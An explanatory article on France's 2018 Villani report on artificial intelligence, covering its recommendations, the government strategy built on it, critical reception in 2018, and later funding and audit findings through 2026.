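# The Villani report on French AI strategy: reception, criticism and legacy

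## What did the report propose, and what did the government adopt?

The Villani report is a set of recommendations on artificial intelligence (AI) that the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani gave the French government in March 2018. Its French title is *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, and the English edition is *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (2018). On 29 March 2018 President Emmanuel Macron drew on it to announce a national AI strategy, backed by about €1.5 billion of public money. The ministries then adopted some of Villani's recommendations, altered others and left out many.

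### The mission

Prime Minister Édouard Philippe commissioned the report. His letter set two aims: to make France and Europe as competitive in AI as possible, and to ensure that the gains reached all of society instead of widening inequality. Villani explained these aims to fellow parliamentarians halfway through the work, at a hearing recorded in OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017). OPECST is the French parliament's joint office for assessing scientific and technological choices, and Villani was its first vice-president.

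The mission was planned for four months but ran for six, from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. Villani worked with Marc Schoenauer, a senior researcher at Inria, France's national research institute for computer science; Bertrand Rondepierre, an engineer at the defence procurement agency; and Yann Bonnet, Charly Berthet, Anne-Charlotte Cornut and François Levin of the National Digital Council, which advises the government on digital policy. According to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018), Villani told parliament in April 2018 that the mission had been extended because the subject was complex, and that the extra time had let the team work quite closely with the government before the strategy came out. Ministers had therefore already discussed with the mission some of what they adopted in March. The mission recommended a national coordinator for AI, and the first one took up the post in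 February 2018, before the mission ended, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) by the Court of Auditors (Cour des comptes), the independent body that audits French public spending and evaluates policy.

Villani built on earlier work. On 14 March 2017 OPECST unanimously adopted a report by the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017), which aimed to calm public fears as much as to guide policy. A week later, President François Hollande received the France IA strategy at a public ceremony, according to the programme in the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *La stratégie IA en France*. Seventeen working groups had prepared the strategy, with about fifty proposals, in under eight weeks. Its follow-up measures, listed in the Observatoire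 de l'IA de Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Chronologie des principales actions des autorités publiques françaises sur l'intelligence artificielle*, included shared computing equipment for research, an interdisciplinary AI centre and data-sharing platforms for three to six industries. The Villani report proposed larger versions of all three. Villani praised France IA as good groundwork done in a hurry, and said the new mission had to find a way from the present situation to the desired one.

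### The case against a European Google

The report argues throughout that the United States and China lead in AI and far outspend Europe. Villani wrote that France and Europe were in many respects already "cybercolonies", a word he borrowed from a 2013 French parliamentary report. The report attributes this to data. Machine-learning systems learn from examples, so whoever holds the examples has the advantage, and a few American and Chinese platforms hold most of them. In France, American platforms received almost 80% of visits to the 25 most popular websites over a month.

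Villani conceded that the platforms had won the contest for personal data. He expected the next contest to be over sector-specific data, such as health or transport data, where Europe's strengths were good research, established industries, large public datasets and a market of almost 500 million people. He therefore argued that France and Europe should invent their own model. The official French summary, Mission Villani's *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018), says they will "not necessarily" find their place through a European Google.

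The report gives the state a role in data sharing because companies seldom share data unprompted. Villani cited an EU-funded study in which around 90% of the businesses surveyed did not share their data with other businesses. The report treats strict privacy law as an asset, since people who trust the rules will let others use their data. It also speculates that Facebook, Amazon and Google would probably have found Europe harder to enter if the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, had existed twenty years earlier.

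Hardware complicates the case for a distinct European model, which may spare France the hopeless task of building a rival search engine but does not lower the cost of computers. Villani told OPECST that American spending on equipment exceeded that of all Europe by tens of billions of dollars, and that Europe would have to close at least some of the gap to remain competitive.

### Six themes

The longest part of the report concerns the economy and data. Villani wanted the state to encourage companies to pool data, with public authorities as the trusted go-between, and in some cases to force private holders to open data of public interest. Industrial policy would concentrate on four sectors: health, the environment, transport and mobility, and defence and security. Each sector would get a shared platform giving researchers, companies and public bodies access to data, software and computing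 power, as well as "sandboxes" in which the authorities temporarily relax certain rules so that firms can test products in the field.

Later accounts count the priority sectors differently, probably because of the report's layout. The French edition, Villani (2018), ends with five annexes, on education, health, agriculture, transport, and defence and security. Education and agriculture are not priority sectors, and the environment, which is one, has its own chapter instead of an annex.

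On research, the mission worried most about the steady departure of scientists to large, mostly American companies. It proposed a national network of interdisciplinary AI institutes that would bring together researchers, including social scientists, with students and firms. The institutes would be "free zones" with much less paperwork and large salary supplements. They would have access to a supercomputer designed for AI and credit on a private European cloud. Villani also wanted to at least double the pay of early-career researchers. He reasoned that France could never match the American giants' salaries, but that the existing gap was putting off even graduates who wanted a public career.

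The chapter on work and employment is the least definite, as Villani told OPECST, because economists disagree about how many jobs AI will destroy or create. Its central proposal is a permanent public laboratory to forecast changes in work and test training schemes on the workers most at risk. A second proposal concerns who pays for retraining. French companies fund training in proportion to their payroll. A firm that writes software for self-driving cars may capture much of the value in its industry with few employees, and so contribute little towards retraining the workers its product displaces. The mission suggested negotiations along whole value chains to correct this, but did not specify a formula. The chapter also sets a target of tripling the number of people trained in AI within three years, at every level from two-year degrees to doctorates.

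According to the ecology chapter, AI can help manage energy use or track biodiversity, but it also consumes power and materials. Villani proposed a public platform with a simple calculator so that citizens could compare the environmental footprint of digital products. He also proposed releasing public data on weather, farming, energy, transport and waste by 2019.

On ethics, the mission dealt with algorithms already in use rather than speculation about machines that threaten humanity. Many of these algorithms are "black boxes" whose designers can see the inputs and outputs but cannot fully explain the steps between. Villani proposed a group of certified public experts who could audit algorithms and databases, for instance in a court case. Developers would carry out a discrimination impact assessment, modelled on the privacy assessment that the GDPR already requires for some uses of data.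 An independent national committee would lead public debate and issue opinions.

The last theme, inclusion and diversity, begins with the small number of women in computing, which the mission considered both unjust and a source of biased systems. It set a target of 40% women among students in digital subjects by 2020. It also proposed an automated service to help people with administrative procedures, with human mediators for those who could not manage alone.

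### The announcement at the Collège de France

Villani presented the report on 29 March 2018 at the Collège de France, a public research and teaching institution in Paris. *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Cassard, 2019) is the institution's own account of the day. By then, the mission had heard 450 people, and another 1,600 had taken part in an online consultation. Yann LeCun of Facebook discussed the appeal of public research with the research minister, Frédérique Vidal. Demis Hassabis, head of the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, talked with the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, about how to produce AI champions. Germany's research minister and the European commissioner for research spoke about Europe's role.

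Macron announced the strategy at the close of the event. The Court of Auditors lists its four parts as research and higher education, the opening of data, support for the economic sectors that AI would affect most, and an ethical framework. These follow the report fairly closely, but omit work, ecology and inclusion as headings. The emphasis on data also changed. Villani wanted wider access mainly for public bodies, researchers and smaller firms, whereas Macron, as quoted by Cassard, tied it to the emergence of French AI "champions".

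Macron specified a national research programme coordinated by Inria, four or five institutes, individual chairs to attract leading scientists, and twice as many places for AI training in higher education. He also planned a health data platform and, according to Digital Watch's *French president launches national AI strategy*, rules letting companies experiment in several industries, which correspond to Villani's sandboxes.

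### What survived the passage into policy

The research proposals fared best. *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur, de la Recherche et de l'Innovation, 2018) names four projects shortlisted by November 2018, in Paris, Grenoble, Nice and Toulouse. They had until the end of January 2019 to submit full plans to an international jury, and they became the 3IA institutes (from *instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle*). Villani had spoken of four to six centres, so the network was at the low end of his range. The supercomputer, later named Jean Zay, was due to arrive near Paris in early 2019 with more than a thousand graphics processors, the chips that run most machine learning.

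The government also launched the Health Data Hub, a state platform to give researchers access to French health data, on 12 October 2018, following the report's recommendation for a health platform suited to AI. A small "Lab IA" inside the state's digital directorate, DINSIC, began helping ministries with their first projects, a role similar to the one Villani had proposed for a pool of about thirty specialists. DINSIC's slides on the strategy list the same four priority sectors as the report.

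The government changed other proposals before adopting them. Villani proposed tripling the number of people trained in AI, but the government settled on doubling it. The ministry gave a firm figure only for doctoral students, whose yearly number would rise from 250 to 500. Instead of a general pay rise for young researchers, the ministry offered forty chairs outside the institutes and permission for researchers to spend half their working week on a private project, up from a fifth. These measures suit scientists who already have a reputation or an industrial partner, but do little for graduates deciding whether to enter public research, who were Villani's main concern.

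The government also left compulsion out of its data policy. Villani would have forced some private holders to open their data, but Macron said he hoped "to start a debate across Europe" on access to large private databases, as PSA BDP reported in *Macron eyes AI at European level* (2018). A voluntary call for data-sharing projects followed in France that September and drew more than seventy replies in two months.

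Macron's most visible proposal on ethics was an independent international body of AI experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A week after the announcement, Villani told OPECST that the government had not yet decided whether the national ethics committee would be a new independent body or an extra chamber of the existing bioethics committee.

The ministry's November summary of the strategy leaves out several proposals: a public laboratory on work, a new way of paying for retraining, a footprint calculator and a target for women students. It includes a promise of more transparent algorithms, but not the certified experts who would audit them. All the missing proposals except the auditors come from the three themes that had no axis of their own in Macron's speech.

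### The three phases

The strategy has since changed direction twice. The Court of Auditors gives the aims of each phase, and the Observatoire de l'IA de Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne gives the exact launch date of the second. The third phase began with *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA*, a government file from the Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle dated 6 February 2025, and with Macron's announcement at the AI summit in Paris that month.

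| Phase | Dates | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| First | Announced 29 March 2018; ran to 2022 | Strengthen French research in AI |
| Second | Launched 8 November 2021; carried out mostly from 2023 to 2025 | Spread AI through the economy and train more specialists |
| Third | Announced February 2025 | Speed up the use of AI in companies |

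## How did researchers, companies and critics receive it in 2018?

The first reactions to the Villani report were mostly favourable. Members of parliament, start-ups and defence analysts each found something in it for their own field. The sharpest criticism came within a day from a technology consultant who thought Villani had covered ethics well but industry badly.

### Parliament, start-ups and defence analysts

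Villani presented the report to parliament on 5 April 2018, a week after its publication, at a joint hearing of OPECST and the National Assembly's economic affairs committee. According to OPECST's minutes, the deputy Barbara Bessot Ballot told him that even the greatest sceptics were won over in the end. Gérard Longuet, the senator who chaired OPECST, liked that Villani had gone beyond a survey of the field and pointed to what the state could do. Claude de Ganay, co-author of OPECST's 2017 report, was pleased that the mission had drawn on that work, and proposed that OPECST monitor how the government carried out the strategy and whether it was funded. All of them were speaking to a colleague, so some of their praise was courtesy.

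Other deputies raised specific concerns. Huguette Tiegna valued Villani's link between AI and the ecological transition, but feared that servers would use up the energy that AI saved elsewhere. Villani answered that large dedicated computing centres waste less than scattered machines, that their heat can be reused, and that new chips would need less power. Jean-Luc Fugit, a former researcher, found the report fascinating but its account of future jobs still rather vague. Marie-Noëlle Battistel thought that Villani had paid less attention to software than to data, and said that AI could not prosper without a strong industry. Villani replied that researchers around the world share their algorithms, so most of the added value comes from having data and being able to experiment with it. He cited a medical study whose results had depended far more on the quality of the database than on the choice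 of algorithm.

The breadth that Tiegna liked was unusual. In *Portrait 2018 des recommandations internationales en éthique de l'IA*, Gibert, Mondin and Chicoisne (2018) compared the Villani report with six other documents on AI ethics, including Google's principles and a report by the CNIL, the French data protection authority. They extracted 230 ethical recommendations and labelled each by its values and themes. Few concerned the environment, a label that appears only 15 times across all seven documents, compared with 62 for social justice. Villani's report gave the subject more room than any other and was the only one to discuss how to encourage an ecological transition. They also noted that he emphasized the effects of automation on jobs.

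Start-ups were enthusiastic too. The American technology site VentureBeat reported that Rand Hindi, co-founder of the French company Snips, praised the report on the day of its release for favouring AI that does not rely on massive data collection. Snips was building a product of this kind, which kept users' data on their own devices. Hindi's description covers only part of the report. Villani wanted strict protection for personal data, but his main economic proposal was that companies should pool far more of their data.

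Some of the other praise came through public relations agencies. They offered journalists comments from the heads of Snips, Dataiku, Vekia, HiPay and several other start-ups, according to *Ce que révèle le Rapport Villani*, a post that the technology consultant Olivier Ezratty published on his blog, Opinions Libres, on 30 March 2018. Some of the comments were bland enough to suit almost any government report. They show that start-ups wanted to be mentioned in coverage of the report, but are weak evidence of what their founders thought of its recommendations.

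Analysts at IRIS, a French think tank on international affairs, focused on the report's defence chapter. In *Villani's Report* (2018), they explained that civilian industry had once drawn on military research, but civilian companies now led in AI. They therefore welcomed Villani's plan to bring soldiers, scientists and firms together on a shared platform, with controlled access to operational data, and called the report a decisive step. They also found that it closely resembled American and Chinese policy, especially DARPA, the agency that funds risky defence research in the United States, and China's "civil-military fusion". Villani had argued that Europe should invent its own model, but IRIS liked the defence chapter partly because it followed models that had already worked elsewhere.

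### Ezratty's case on industry

Ezratty's post is the fullest critique from 2018. He criticised the report more than the government's strategy, which he found slightly bolder. He admired the introduction, thought the ethics well documented and applauded the aim of bringing more girls into computing, but he could not find a plan for making French companies leaders in AI. The mission had put an ambitious industrial policy first among its lines of work in December 2017, and Ezratty saw little of it in the final text. The France IA report of March 2017 had at least analysed where the country stood. Ezratty wrote that Villani went straight to solutions without defining the kind of industrial leadership he wanted.

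Ezratty also doubted that data would have the effect Villani expected. He thought data becomes valuable only when a company turns it into a product that people use worldwide, and that the more open the data is, the less it sets any one company apart. This is a serious objection to Macron's hope that open data would produce French champions. It is a weaker objection to Villani's own aim of letting smaller firms and public bodies catch up with the platforms, because shared data can help them do that even if it gives none of them an edge over the others.

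Ezratty's post is most concrete in its complaints about individual industries. The report's transport pages do not mention 5G networks or name Valeo, Transdev, Keolis or Navya, French companies with an obvious interest in self-driving vehicles. The health pages omit the national genomics plan of 2016. A section presented as a proposal for innovation in AI chips ends by recommending a supercomputer for researchers, and leaves out French and European chipmakers such as STMicroelectronics and Kalray. Ezratty mistook the five annexes for the list of priority sectors, so he also blamed Villani for weak industrial plans in agriculture, which was not a priority. Transport and health were priorities, so his criticism of those sections does not depend on that mistake.

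A month later, a co-author of an AI report by the National Academy of Technologies of France took up Ezratty's review in the blog post *Artificial Intelligence Applications Ecosystem* (2018) and agreed that Villani lacked a "systemic vision". The author argued that France's weakness was demand, because it had enough scientists, start-ups and software but too few company bosses who wanted to use them. In the author's account, a company applies an algorithm to its data, offers a service, attracts users, and collects new data from them to improve the service. This cycle repeats, so a small handicap at any step grows each time. France was already strong in the first step, the science, and better science would do little for the later ones. The author also warned against choosing battles too firmly in a young field, which conflicts with Villani's choice of four priority sectors.

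Villani did address demand, proposing an information desk for companies looking to buy AI, quality labels for French products, and changes to public procurement. Ezratty thought these measures were poor. He wrote that an AI label would soon be as useless as a sticker reading "contains software", and that selling to the state was the most dangerous trap a French start-up could fall into.

### Petit's warning

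Antoine Petit, president of the national research centre CNRS, made the best-known objection on stage at the Collège de France on the day of the announcement. He warned the French against becoming specialists in ethics while the Chinese and the Americans became specialists in business, and said nobody should pretend that the whole world shared the same ethical values. The audience applauded loudly, according to Ezratty.

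Besse, Garivier and colleagues (2018) soon quoted Petit's remark in *Un bref aperçu du rapport Villani 2018*, a set of slides summarising the report for fellow researchers in Toulouse. They placed it below the question "Angélisme?", a French word for well-meaning naivety. Most of their slides described the report's proposals on data, research, ethics and education without praise or blame. Their own comments on the ethics chapter were more technical than Petit's. They asked whether Villani had overlooked existing research on fair learning, which tries to stop models from treating groups unequally, and on disparate impact, the harm that an apparently neutral rule can do to one group. They also asked about the quality of decisions, since an algorithm can treat every group alike and still be wrong.

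Petit told the conference that the report itself was "not so important", because earlier reports had led to nothing, but that the presence of ministers and the president was a good sign, VentureBeat reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who shared the session with Petit, liked the report's aim of handling AI safely.

Mounir Mahjoubi, the minister for digital affairs, held the opposite view from Petit. In Ezratty's summary, Mahjoubi argued that AI must serve society and the common good and cannot be a purely economic matter. He does not seem to have been answering Petit, because his debate on data and citizens comes before Petit's on global competition in the programme that Cassard reproduces.

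Ezratty wanted France to have both ethics and business, although Petit's contrast suggests that a country must choose between them. He feared that France would end up with neither, because people would keep using foreign products whose makers would decide how ethical they were. If he is right, a country needs an industry partly for the sake of its ethics. Cutting the ethics chapter would not have filled the report's gaps on chips, 5G or sales abroad, and the longest part of the report was already about the economy and data. Gibert and colleagues, who compared the report with other documents on ethics, noticed how much space it gave to economic and political questions, while Ezratty noticed the ethics because he was judging it as an industrial plan.

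Ethical rules can still burden companies. Ezratty saw studying an innovation's effects before it arrives as a new version of the precautionary principle, and he thought it was too early to address the ethics of such an immature technology. He recommended a post by the business-school professor Philippe Silberzahn, who called Villani's position on AI and ethics a *contresens navrant* (a dismal misreading) in the title. The National Academy of Technologies author wanted regulators to apply the GDPR more gently so that firms could experiment. But the GDPR was due to take effect in May 2018 whatever Villani recommended, and Snips hoped to profit from strict privacy. The thin industrial policy seems to be a separate weakness, not a result of the attention to ethics.

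### Five to ten minutes each

Ezratty blamed much of this on how the mission had worked. It heard about 420 people by his count, or 450 by the Collège de France's. They met in groups of 5 to 20 for around two hours, and each guest had five to ten minutes to speak and answer questions. Ezratty complained that many of them knew little about AI in practice and defended their own interests. He said researchers wanted research funding, lawyers wanted new laws, investors wanted to invest, and few guests offered an overall view. He compared the result to a badly trained machine-learning model that converges on a bland average.

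The figures only partly support him. A two-hour session has room for 12 to 24 people at five to ten minutes each, so guests in the smaller groups probably had longer. Even at that rate, the total comes to between 35 and 70 hours. The National Academy of Technologies based its report on about twenty two-hour interviews, or roughly 40 hours. Villani's team spent a similar amount of time listening but spread it over some twenty times as many people. Hearing many people briefly suits a mission meant to collect proposals and win support, but it is a poor way to learn how the chip industry works, and Ezratty found chips one of the most superficially treated subjects.

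He also thought that researchers had got more of what they asked for than entrepreneurs, some of whom found none of their ideas in the report. He attributed this to the presence of two researchers on the seven-member mission, Marc Schoenauer and Villani, who led it. Many of the research proposals, such as better pay at the start of a career, had little to do with AI in particular. Alain Prochiantz, the head of the Collège de France, welcomed this. According to Cassard, he told the conference that the report raised problems common to all French research, and asked for more money for science as a whole.

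### The missing subject of general AI

Ezratty saw a major gap in the research chapter around artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could handle the full range of intellectual tasks, and called it an elephant in the room. DeepMind, which was about to open a laboratory in Paris, was already working on it, as were smaller companies such as Numenta and the Swiss firm nnaisense. He wanted to know what France was looking for in this field and which scientific and ethical problems it might try to solve.

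The report's structure supports his point. The table of contents in Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues (2018) has no heading on general AI under research or ethics. The ethics section on keeping control deals with predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Yet the introduction defines AI as an attempt to understand and reproduce human cognition, which is close to the aim of general AI. A page later, it mentions the "myth of the Singularity" among the new stories and fears that AI has inspired. The Singularity is the idea that machines will surpass human intelligence and then improve beyond human control, and the introduction gives no argument for calling it a myth.

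Villani was more explicit in parliament. He told OPECST that the danger, "now and for a long time", was not that AI would become autonomous. He said his whole team believed this, as did every European expert working on the subject and leading figures such as Yann LeCun. He worried instead about growing inequality and deliberate manipulation, and gave the example of Cambridge Analytica, the firm then accused of using Facebook data to influence voters. This explains why he left the subject out of the ethics chapter, but it does not answer Ezratty's question about research, since a government may think general AI is distant and still want some of its scientists to work on it.

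The Villani report was typical in this respect. Gibert and colleagues compared seven documents and thought none came close to the existential questions raised by writers such as Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent machines. They read all seven as recommending cautious, gradual adaptation to new technology, and suggested that the people who wrote them may have avoided divisive subjects to win broad agreement.

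### Culture, unions and the public

The artist Grégory Chatonsky criticized the report on other grounds in the undated essay *Une intelligence (artificielle) sans imagination*. He accused Villani of naivety for treating companies as reliable partners of the state and ignoring the concentration of wealth. He also accused him of "solutionism" on ecology, for believing that AI, once made greener, would solve the environmental problem as a whole. Villani did not go that far in the report. He proposed using AI to manage energy and, separately, reducing the energy that AI consumes. Tiegna raised the same doubt more precisely by asking whether AI would save more than it consumed.

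Chatonsky's main objection was that Villani had promised to give AI a meaning and then left out culture. He argued that American companies understand that people adopt a technology because they desire it, and that stories and images create the desire. French public works traditionally set aside 1% of their budget for art, but he found no public policy for art in the plans for AI. Villani and colleagues left culture out deliberately, writing that AI affects every field, including sport and culture, and that covering them all would have made the document indigestible. They printed a few short stories by science-fiction writers but made no proposals for artists.

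At least one academic took up the report's claim that AI research is inseparable from the fears and fantasies of novels and films. In November 2018, Kyrou (2018) applied the claim to the Californian technology giants in *Les imaginaires de l'intelligence artificielle*, using the report as a starting point for a wider argument about how imagination shapes technology.

Ezratty complained that the news media had all repeated the report's talking points. He links to two French press articles on the report, and at least their headlines fit that description. *Le Parisien* announced that Villani wanted to double researchers' salaries, and *Le Point* listed ten concrete proposals.

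Trade unions and digital rights groups had good reason to comment on Villani's proposals on automation and data sharing, but there seems to be little record of their views in the debate. One exception, the CGT's undated brochure *Intelligence artificielle*, hardly judges the report. It records a colloquium at which a speaker for the CGT, one of France's largest union confederations, said that AI had no real definition and fell back on Villani's. Nobody in this debate polled the public, and the mission's online consultation took place before the report existed. The commentary of 2018 therefore shows which objections specialists raised, but not how many people shared them.

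A few members of the public put questions online during the OPECST hearing, and one asked whether it was contradictory to want France to lead in AI while helping American and Asian giants to set up there. The question concerned the government's strategy more than the report, since DeepMind, Samsung and Fujitsu had all announced new or larger Paris laboratories on the day of Macron's speech. Villani replied that their interest proved the quality of French science and that protectionism would waste it. But he admitted that fellow researchers were very worried that the new laboratories would absorb public-sector scientists unless public research improved. Ezratty compared the arrivals to wolves let into the sheepfold and expected them to push up salaries at the expense of French employers. He still thought them good for France on balance, because they could attract capital and help local start-ups.

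## Were the money and the European ambition enough?

The French government announced €1.5 billion for AI between 2018 and 2022, but committed less than €1.3 billion, and very little of that to the economy. Macron set the budget, so critics who thought it too small were judging the government's strategy rather than the Villani report. The complaint that the plan was too French was about the report itself.

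### Where the €1.5 billion came from

Macron's office gave the figure shortly before the speech, according to Inquirer Technology's *France prepares 1.5 billion euro push to foster AI research* (2018). The research ministry, MESRI, said the money covered the whole presidential term and nearly €400 million of it would go to calls for projects, in which applicants compete for grants. Ezratty calculated that the full sum came to at least €300 million a year, and expected the government to take it from a €10 billion innovation plan it had already announced. The state had planned to invest the €10 billion and spend only the returns, which it also estimated at about €300 million a year.

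Ezratty was partly right. The Court of Auditors found that the first phase relied mainly on existing money. Ministries moved some of it from other budget lines, and the innovation fund was one of several sources for the rest, along with the state's investment programmes, a fund for modernising public services and a plan for workers' skills. This let the government make announcements and start quickly without creating new schemes, but it did not guarantee lasting funding. The Court gave no figure for the redeployed share, so it is unclear how much of the €1.5 billion was new.

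Bertrand Pailhès, the first national coordinator for AI, described the money differently. At a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019), he called it the "additional effort" due to the strategy, on top of what public laboratories already spent. The two accounts are compatible if the money was new to AI but came from elsewhere in the state budget. Even so, "AI" was loosely defined. Pailhès counted about €80 million for the Health Data Hub, though he said some of its users would need only ordinary statistics.

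### Beside China, Alibaba and Germany

That spring, an editorial in the magazine European Scientist compared the French sum with the €13 billion that China would have invested between 2016 and 2019 and the $15 billion promised by the Chinese company Alibaba. Pailhès later gave parliament a similar figure for the Chinese government, $13.5 billion over three years, taken from the newspaper *La Tribune*.

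Ezratty thought the Alibaba comparison was misleading, although he was hard on the report in other respects. Most of the $15 billion was a reserve for buying other companies, and Alibaba planned to recruit only 100 AI researchers. Technology companies also combine research and product development in their figures, and he estimated that the largest employ at least 25 developers for every researcher. He preferred to compare France's public spending with that of other European countries, and by that standard he thought Macron's announcements were respectable.

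This answers the comparison with Alibaba, but not the one with the Chinese government. At the exchange rate of the time, France planned to spend about $370 million a year and China $4.5 billion, roughly twelve times as much. China has about twenty times as many people, so the French state was promising more per head. But countries compete for the same scientists and buy the same chips, so total spending matters more. Pailhès told parliament that the new French research chairs were worth between €250,000 and €1 million each, while the biggest names in American and Canadian AI could expect €5 million to €20 million.

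France trailed some of its neighbours, as well as the United States, in computing power. When the Jean Zay supercomputer entered service in 2019, it had a capacity of 16 petaflops, or 16 million billion calculations a second. The Court compared this with 200 for Summit in the United States, 25 for Piz Daint in Switzerland and 22 for Marconi 100 in Italy. Three extensions had raised Jean Zay's capacity to 37 petaflops by June 2022, but after each one researchers still asked for more computing time than the machine could offer.

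In the consultancy Access Partnership's *France's AI Funding Can't Match China's, But It Doesn't Need To*, the analyst Kirsten Williams argued that France did not have to outspend other countries. Like Canada, she wrote, it could attract companies through good universities, cooperation between the state and industry, and an ethical approach that other countries might copy. She pointed out that the United States had attracted up to $18 billion in private investment without a national strategy. Germany had promised €3 billion by 2025, twice the French total, but had budgeted only €50 million for 2019, which she thought might push it to work with France.

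Williams's argument supports a modest aim. She wrote that €1.5 billion and a focus on ethics would not make France the world leader, and her early evidence of success was mostly companies' announcements. Some of her figures also need caution. She wrote that China planned to invest $1 trillion in AI by 2030. Even spread over twelve years, that would be about eighteen times the yearly rate that Pailhès quoted.

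### What the first phase committed

Public money passes through three stages. The state programmes it in a budget, commits it to a recipient and finally pays it. The Court reconstructed the first two stages for 2018 to 2022, in millions of euros:

| Area | Programmed | Committed | Committed as a share of programmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 | 588 | 132% |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 | 89% |
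| Public services and data | 154 | 204 | 132% |
| Economy | 390 | 114 | 29% |
| Higher education, excluding doctorates | 128 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 | 83% |

The 83% rate is notable because the shortfall was uneven. Spending on the economy fell €276 million short, more than the €255 million missing from the total. Research went €143 million over its budget, which added to the report's tilt towards researchers that Ezratty had criticised.

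The economic part of the strategy fell behind early. The government presented it only in July 2019, and its aims and budget kept changing. Two months later, Pailhès told parliament that all the research measures had started but the state had no major instrument for spreading AI through the economy. Officials were still diagnosing the problem with training for people already in work.

The totals are approximate. The Court reported that the administrations in charge had not rigorously tracked what they programmed, committed and spent, and had great difficulty producing consistent figures when auditors asked. Earlier figures differ from the Court's. Campus France's *Artificial intelligence* put the national research strategy at €665 million, and Pailhès put research funding at about €700 million, but the Court's table lists €445 million programmed, or €573 million with higher education. For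 the economy, Pailhès gave a figure of about €290 million and the Court €390 million.

Different definitions may explain part of this, since it was hard to decide how much of a general research or innovation fund belonged to the AI strategy. The government nevertheless kept using the round number, calling the first phase a €1.5 billion programme in its November 2021 press release *Nouvelle phase de la stratégie nationale d'intelligence artificielle* (Gouvernement français, 2021). The Court could not establish a reliable figure for the private money that was supposed to accompany the programme.

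### A smaller and slower second phase

For the second phase, the government announced €2.1 billion in November 2021, including €1.5 billion from the state. It eventually budgeted €1.055 billion of public money, almost a third less than the state's announced share. Pressure on public finances forced cuts in 2023, and the arrival of ChatGPT led officials to move money to generative AI, which they had not planned for.

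By 30 June 2025, the state had committed €830 million (79% of the programmed budget) and paid €289 million (27%). The Court states in its summary that 35% of the credits had been used by then. That figure is the share of committed money that the state had paid, not a share of the €1.1 billion.

The payments were slow because programmes started late. Nine research and training centres known as IA Clusters, four of them former 3IA institutes, had the largest budget in the phase. The government announced the scheme in November 2021 but did not commit any money until November 2024, two years after the candidates applied. Meanwhile it cut the budget from €450 million to €360 million and the contracts from seven years to five. Investments above €15 million also needed the prime minister's approval, which took several months.

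This phase was meant for the wider economy, but research and higher education received €688 million, or 65% of the programmed budget. The only scheme that directly helped companies adopt AI, IA Booster, got €10 million, or 1%. Officials had first planned €25 million, then decided that investing in promising French start-ups would do more for the economy as a whole. Graduates and start-ups can bring AI into other firms, but a company that does not know what to buy gains little from either in the short term.

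The strategy's budget understates what France spent on AI. Officials counted €3.4 billion committed to AI by the end of 2024 within France 2030, the €54 billion investment plan that financed the strategy's second phase. That total includes money from programmes in areas such as electronics and cloud computing, and the Court did not regard this spending as a coherent AI policy. The Court calculated that the state had committed about €250 million a year to the strategy itself in the first phase, against €310 million planned, and €280 million a year in the second, against €520 million planned.

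### From €1.5 billion to €109 billion

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, France announced €109 billion of investment in AI over the coming years. This is more than seventy times the 2018 sum, but the two aren't directly comparable because the new money was private and promised mainly for data centres and computing. The Court agreed that the state could not pay for such infrastructure alone, and wanted new partnerships with companies to run it as well as build it.

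The Court judged that the public money announced for the third phase by the autumn of 2025 was far below the amounts of the first two phases. The individual sums it listed come to €335 million, including €100 million for ambitious industrial projects and €25 million for chips and related software. The other €210 million was not new, since the government had already planned €170 million of it in its cloud strategy and had carried over €40 million for research chairs from the second phase.

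The dispute returned to parliament on 14 July 2026, when Antoine Valentin, a deputy on the right, put a written question, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, to the minister for AI. He contrasted the €109 billion, and another €655 million that he said the government had announced through France 2030 in June 2026, with the Court's finding that the government had barely acted on training and the spread of AI. He asked for a target-by-target account of the first two phases, including a goal of winning 10% to 15% of the world market for embedded AI (AI that runs inside devices) by 2025.

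The €655 million equals about three-fifths of the whole second-phase budget, so it could partly address the Court's complaint about the third phase. How far it does so depends on how many years it covers and how much of it is new, and both are worth checking given experience since 2018.

Valentin also cited Stanford University's AI Index, which put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. This is a fairer comparison than the one with Alibaba, because both sums are private, but it still makes France look stronger than it is by comparing several years of promises with one year of actual investment. His claim that the Court's November 2025 report noted that the coordinator's post had stayed empty until March 2026 is wrong as stated, because the report came out four months before that date.

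International rankings are more favourable. In 2018 ministers wanted to confirm France's place among the top five countries in AI and make it the European leader, according to Campus France. A year later Pailhès was unsure where between fifth and eighth France ranked in research. The Court reported that France rose from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. That rise is too sudden to credit mainly to a strategy that had paid out €289 million by the middle of 2025. The Court judged that France was comparable to its competitors, other than the United States and China, on most AI innovations.

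### 113 proposals out of 135

Villani had called for a French and European strategy, but Ezratty thought the European part was decorative. He counted 135 proposals in the report and classed 113 as concerning the use of AI and its market in France. He remarked that an Israeli or Estonian plan would never focus so much on its home market. He found no proper section on helping French companies sell abroad, and suggested that future missions write one line about foreign markets for every line about the domestic one.

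The count is less damaging than it looks, because a French government can change researchers' pay, university places and access to public data by itself, while a European measure needs others to agree. Ezratty accepted that the education proposals were rightly about France. His point is stronger for industry, where a digital company usually needs a large and uniform market from the start. He argued that France is too small to provide one and Europe too fragmented. A report that called for an alternative to the American and Chinese platforms had to explain how a French firm would overcome that obstacle.

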